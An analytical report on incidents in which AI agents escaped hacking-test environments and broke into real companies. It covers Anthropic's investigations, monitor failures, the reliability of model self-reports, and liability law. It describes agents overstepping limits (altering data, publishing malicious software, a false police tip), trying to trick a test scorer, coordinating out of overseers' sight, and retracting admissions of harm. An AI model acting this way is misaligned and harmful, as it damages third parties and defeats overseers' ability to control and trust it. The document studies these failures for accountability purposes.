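In 2026, during tests of their hacking skills, several AI agents broke into the computers of real companies, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop them. These agents did much more on their own than a diagnostic system, which gives a result and leaves a doctor to decide what to do with it.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents coordinated the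 hack over several days on an unapproved message board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of messages at more than 70,000. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt adds that the agents tried to trick the program that scored the test into accepting cheats. At least one agent refused to take part, and its reasoning described another agent's uploads as malicious, according to a quote a reader posted when the report appeared on the forum LessWrong.

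The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which found three break-ins. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' actions and found no other case as serious.

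All four cases began as "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Claude model | How it left the exercise | What it did to real systems | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Took over an outside machine and read one person's information | The run reached its length limit |
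| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded and altered user data | It lost access |
| Mythos 5 | It treated the open internet as part of the exercise | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically | Broke into another company's systems | It recognised the company as real and stopped |

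### From a false belief to a reckless model

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is a fault in how the model itself is inclined to behave. On this account, the models had been told they were in a simulation, mistook real companies for part of it, and attacked them as the exercise required. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 had gone further than it should have, regardless of what it believed. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

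A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security and two faults in the models. On 9 September, Anthropic examined these faults in a much longer assessment. It called one biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively to justify their actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. The company also withdrew its earlier strong claims about the models' beliefs, because it had based them only on the models' own statements.

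The evidence for the change is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. The model clearly identified such signs in its written reasoning only three times during the attack, in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to the attack, changing what it saw. When they gave it stronger signs that the internet was real, it wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as before. If a false belief had been driving the attack, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. Only a flat statement that the host was real stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way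 to carry it out in 22% of runs.

The research model stopped in the original run, but that also looks less reassuring after further testing. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

Part of the July explanation still holds for Opus 4.7. The model correctly identified the company as real but wrongly treated it as a permitted target, because it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. It hardly ever checked whether it had permission. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of runs in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a direct order from the operator reduced it to zero.

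The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still thinks that sealed environments would have prevented all of the incidents, but a more careful model would also have stopped. The September account is more awkward for Anthropic, which sells the models, and that is some reason to believe it. An engineer can quickly correct a wrong setting, but a model that dismisses inconvenient evidence in a test might also do so when customers use it. Anthropic considers that unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and its usual safeguards are on.

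### How far to trust a model's account of itself

Anthropic paused the transcript of the attack at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm. The model said it might be 13% of the time normally, and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and was asked why it was carrying on, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down in only 7%.

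People also justify themselves after the fact, and investigators are used to doubting them. With a model, investigators can return it to the same moment, change one detail, and see whether it acts differently, which is impossible with a human witness. These experiments are imperfect because the altered scene never quite matches the original, but they do not depend on the model being honest or understanding itself.

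A model's admission that it acted without permission should be treated with as much suspicion as its denial. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to attack its target, the model said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model conceded every time that it had none. The follow-up strongly suggests the answer. A company defending the model and a claimant trying to show it was at fault could therefore each get the answer they wanted by choosing their questions.

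It is unclear whether Mythos 5 registered the environment as real even when its reasoning called it simulated. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found signs that it had in 44 of 234 such actions. But these tools can produce false text, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

A model's stated reasoning can also mislead its supervisors. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Hiding the reasoning would not always help, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if the model had not written about the harm it was doing. A sensible supervisor would look at the actions before reading the explanation. The same applies to a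 bank reviewer or a doctor whose software gives reasons for its recommendations.

Answering for an action, in Kiener's sense, means giving the reasons that seemed good at the time. A model cannot reliably do this if the reasons it gives may not be the ones behind its actions. A person has to answer instead, and that person should not base a defence on the model's claim that it meant no harm.

### What "reckless" means here

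In criminal law, a reckless person is usually someone who knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Anthropic defines recklessness as a propensity, which a system can have without being aware of the risk. An engineer might call a cruise control reckless in the same way if it kept accelerating into fog. Recklessness in this sense is a defect that the developer is responsible for.

The stricter meaning does not clearly fit Mythos 5, which had partial understanding but too little control over its behaviour to meet List's conditions for holding an AI system responsible. Shortly after it committed to publishing the malicious software, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions could have real effects, and it went ahead. But those answers are more self-reports from the model. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately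 before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier. We would probably consider a person who lost track of an instruction that quickly to be impaired rather than defiant.

In any case, no court could find the model reckless. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI is not currently a legal person, so it has no legal duty to obey the law.

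The best reason to treat the recklessness as a defect is that people had a choice about it. Anthropic says it trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks meant to teach appropriate limits. These included impossible tasks on which the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic released it because employees found it much more usable and there was some weak evidence that the practice made the model lazy. The company now calls that decision "a mistake stemming from imperfect information".

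Anthropic could try out two finished versions of the model and keep the more convenient one, unlike the parents to whom List compares designers. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, so this choice may not explain the attack, but it does make Anthropic answerable for releasing a model prone to such reasoning.

### The developer, the contractor, the staff and the model

Anthropic had the most control. It decided to test the models without their usual safeguards, and it could have checked the connection and watched the runs. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

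The company did not know that the connection was open. But it had already reported milder forms of both faults, including a model that took part in price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. A company that knows its models sometimes find reasons to ignore limits, and then instructs them to hack something, should expect some of them to escape through any gap in the test environment. By the standard Thompson applies to executives, it doesn't matter that nobody could have predicted which outside company the models would reach.

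Anthropic will have less excuse in future because it can no longer claim to be surprised by such behaviour. In a simulation designed to provoke it, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. Those rates are probably higher than in normal use, and the newer models acted this way only when they had correctly concluded that the situation was fake.

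The test contractor, Irregular, built the environments. In July, Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular could have tested the connection, and in one exercise it had given the fictional company a name that matched a real web address. It probably knew less than Anthropic about how the models behaved when they got stuck. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as one problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four separate model failures. This is a fair explanation of why the models could get out, but not of why they then attacked real systems.

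Anthropic now asks such partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. They should also phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". This makes it easier to assign fault, because an order still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas anyone who relied on a false description has an excuse.

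The staff are harder to judge because Anthropic has named nobody. Some reviewers dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use. By spring 2026, new tasks were arriving faster than the company could vet them. When it froze changes in April to catch up, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. If reviewers had too little time, whoever set the pace is more to blame than they are, as with the bank's manager and her quotas.

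Anthropic cites a "blameless postmortem culture", the practice of studying a failure without blaming individuals so that people will admit what they did. The company is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", so it accepts a duty to put things right but leaves open who was at fault. Blameless postmortems probably helped the company learn about its mistakes, but they also leave outsiders unable to tell whether a failure happened because, for example, a reviewer was overworked or a manager ignored a warning.

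The models had less control than their persistence suggests. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept it going. When Anthropic later gave the research model a clear way to end the task, it always did so within four steps of losing its target. The people who ran the test share the blame for what the model did while it was unable to stop, even though they didn't mean to trap it.

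### A false tip to the police

Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

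The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police objected more to the two months the company took to detect and report the tip, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

A developer's role responsibility includes noticing what its agents do and telling the people affected. A developer can see that a model sent a tip without understanding why the model wrote it, so opacity does not excuse a failure to do either. Only Anthropic had the records, so the police could not have been expected to trace a false lead back to a software test. If a detective had taken the tip seriously, she might have spent those two months on it, and a family might have heard that there was news.

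Anthropic had been quicker to report the break-ins. It identified the first three on 24 July and notified its contractor and the three organisations on 27 July, though it had trouble reaching one of them. The organisations it did reach had not noticed the break-ins. But the attack in January went undetected until August, so detection was a bigger weakness than reporting.

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded to the police tip by telling AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. The force warned that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

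### Investigations from outside

Nearly everything the public knows about Claude's break-ins comes from Anthropic, which has already changed its explanation once. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four break-ins. The agreement has an initial term of eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. In October, the company gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its own employees, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

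METR does not appear to have published any findings on the break-ins yet. In November it released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Similar redactions in a report on the break-ins would make it much harder for readers to judge whether the September explanation is right.

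In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted. A reader on LessWrong still criticised the terms of access as too restrictive. He wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, and he wanted the law to require it if companies would not agree.

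The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such investigations should establish whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Answers to the last two questions would be especially useful here, since Anthropic has identified a training decision it regrets but no definite cause.

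The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report of 4 December. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Since August, the AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

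The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) mentions a possible obstacle. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. The exemption is sensible for a model in a sealed laboratory, which endangers nobody, but much less sensible for a test that has reached other people's computers.

### A hacking law that requires intent

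*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) notes that the law would be clear if a person had broken into these companies. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. Anthropic's staff intended an attack on a fictional company, and Irregular's staff intended to host it. No person intended to enter a real company's systems. Opus 4.7 arguably did, but the law cannot convict it because it is not a person.

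According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an AI agent might do something criminal by human standards without anyone being liable for it. This is more convincing about criminal law than about compensation, because a company whose data Claude altered could sue Anthropic for negligence, which does not require intent. California's Assembly Bill 316 would stop Anthropic from blaming the AI's autonomy in that suit, but it would not establish criminal intent where there was none. Weil's warning applies most clearly where the developer also took reasonable care, because then a negligence claim would fail too.

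Requiring intent also favours people who give vague orders. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, many people who would not tell a machine to lie were willing to set it to maximise profit. A firm that told an agent to find out a rival's prices "however you can" might get stolen data and could then claim it never asked for a theft.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better. They have a good case. Developers know their systems better than regulators do, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to find and fix dangers before release.

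But Bessent also told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, this means strict liability, whereas much of existing law requires proof of fault. Victims also have to know that something happened to them before they can sue. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, shares the administration's faith in liability but thinks the law needs three changes for it to work. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in the law, especially concerning model developers.

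### Liability with and without fault

Members of Congress have proposed two ways to close the gap. As Stanciuc describes them, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would impose a form of strict liability, making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

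Suppose the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered spends $80,000 on cleanup. Under a fault rule, it would have to show that Anthropic was careless. It could probably do so by citing posts in which Anthropic concedes that checking the connection and monitoring the runs would have helped. The company might have more trouble under a rule about limits on hacking skills, because Claude used basic techniques and Anthropic had removed the safeguards to measure what the model could do. The company's lawyers would need to persuade the court that a sealed test environment counts as a limit on skills.

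The choice of liability rule matters more in OpenAI's case. OpenAI could argue that it had been careful, because its environment was isolated and its models got out through a flaw nobody had known about. Hugging Face could reply that a careful company would have noticed agents coordinating on a message board for days, but that argument might fail. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not need to show that OpenAI had been careless.

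In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil defends strict liability by comparing frontier AI with other unusual and dangerous activities, such as keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite. People who do these things must pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were. The comparison suits these tests well because few companies order a powerful agent to hack with its safeguards off, and those that do know why it is risky.

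Strict liability would also allow compensation without settling the dispute over what Claude believed. The security company would need to prove that the model entered its database and what this cost, but would not need to establish whether the model was deceived, biased or reckless. That is a great advantage when the best evidence of the model's state of mind is its own unreliable account. Anthropic would pay even if the mistake was entirely Irregular's, and could use its contract to recover the money.

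Strict liability would not necessarily make developers more careful. Suppose another layer of isolation would cost $500,000 a year and prevent one break-in a year that costs its victim $200,000. Under a fault rule, a court might well find it reasonable to go without the extra layer, and the victim would bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer, which wanted the tests, would pay the $200,000 but still not buy the extra layer, so there would be just as many break-ins.

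The developer might also run fewer tests, which would be a loss if it dropped the ones that reveal dangerous tendencies before release. But it could avoid much of the cost by sealing its test environments properly.

Disclosure is a harder problem, because under either fault or strict liability, a company has a financial reason to keep quiet about break-ins that the victims haven't noticed, such as those Anthropic reported. Under a fault rule, it also has a reason to choose the explanation that makes it look careful. Strict liability removes much of that incentive, because the company owes the same compensation whatever the explanation, but the company still has a reason to keep quiet. Strict liability would therefore work best alongside a legal duty to tell victims within days, with a penalty for silence larger than the damages a company could avoid.
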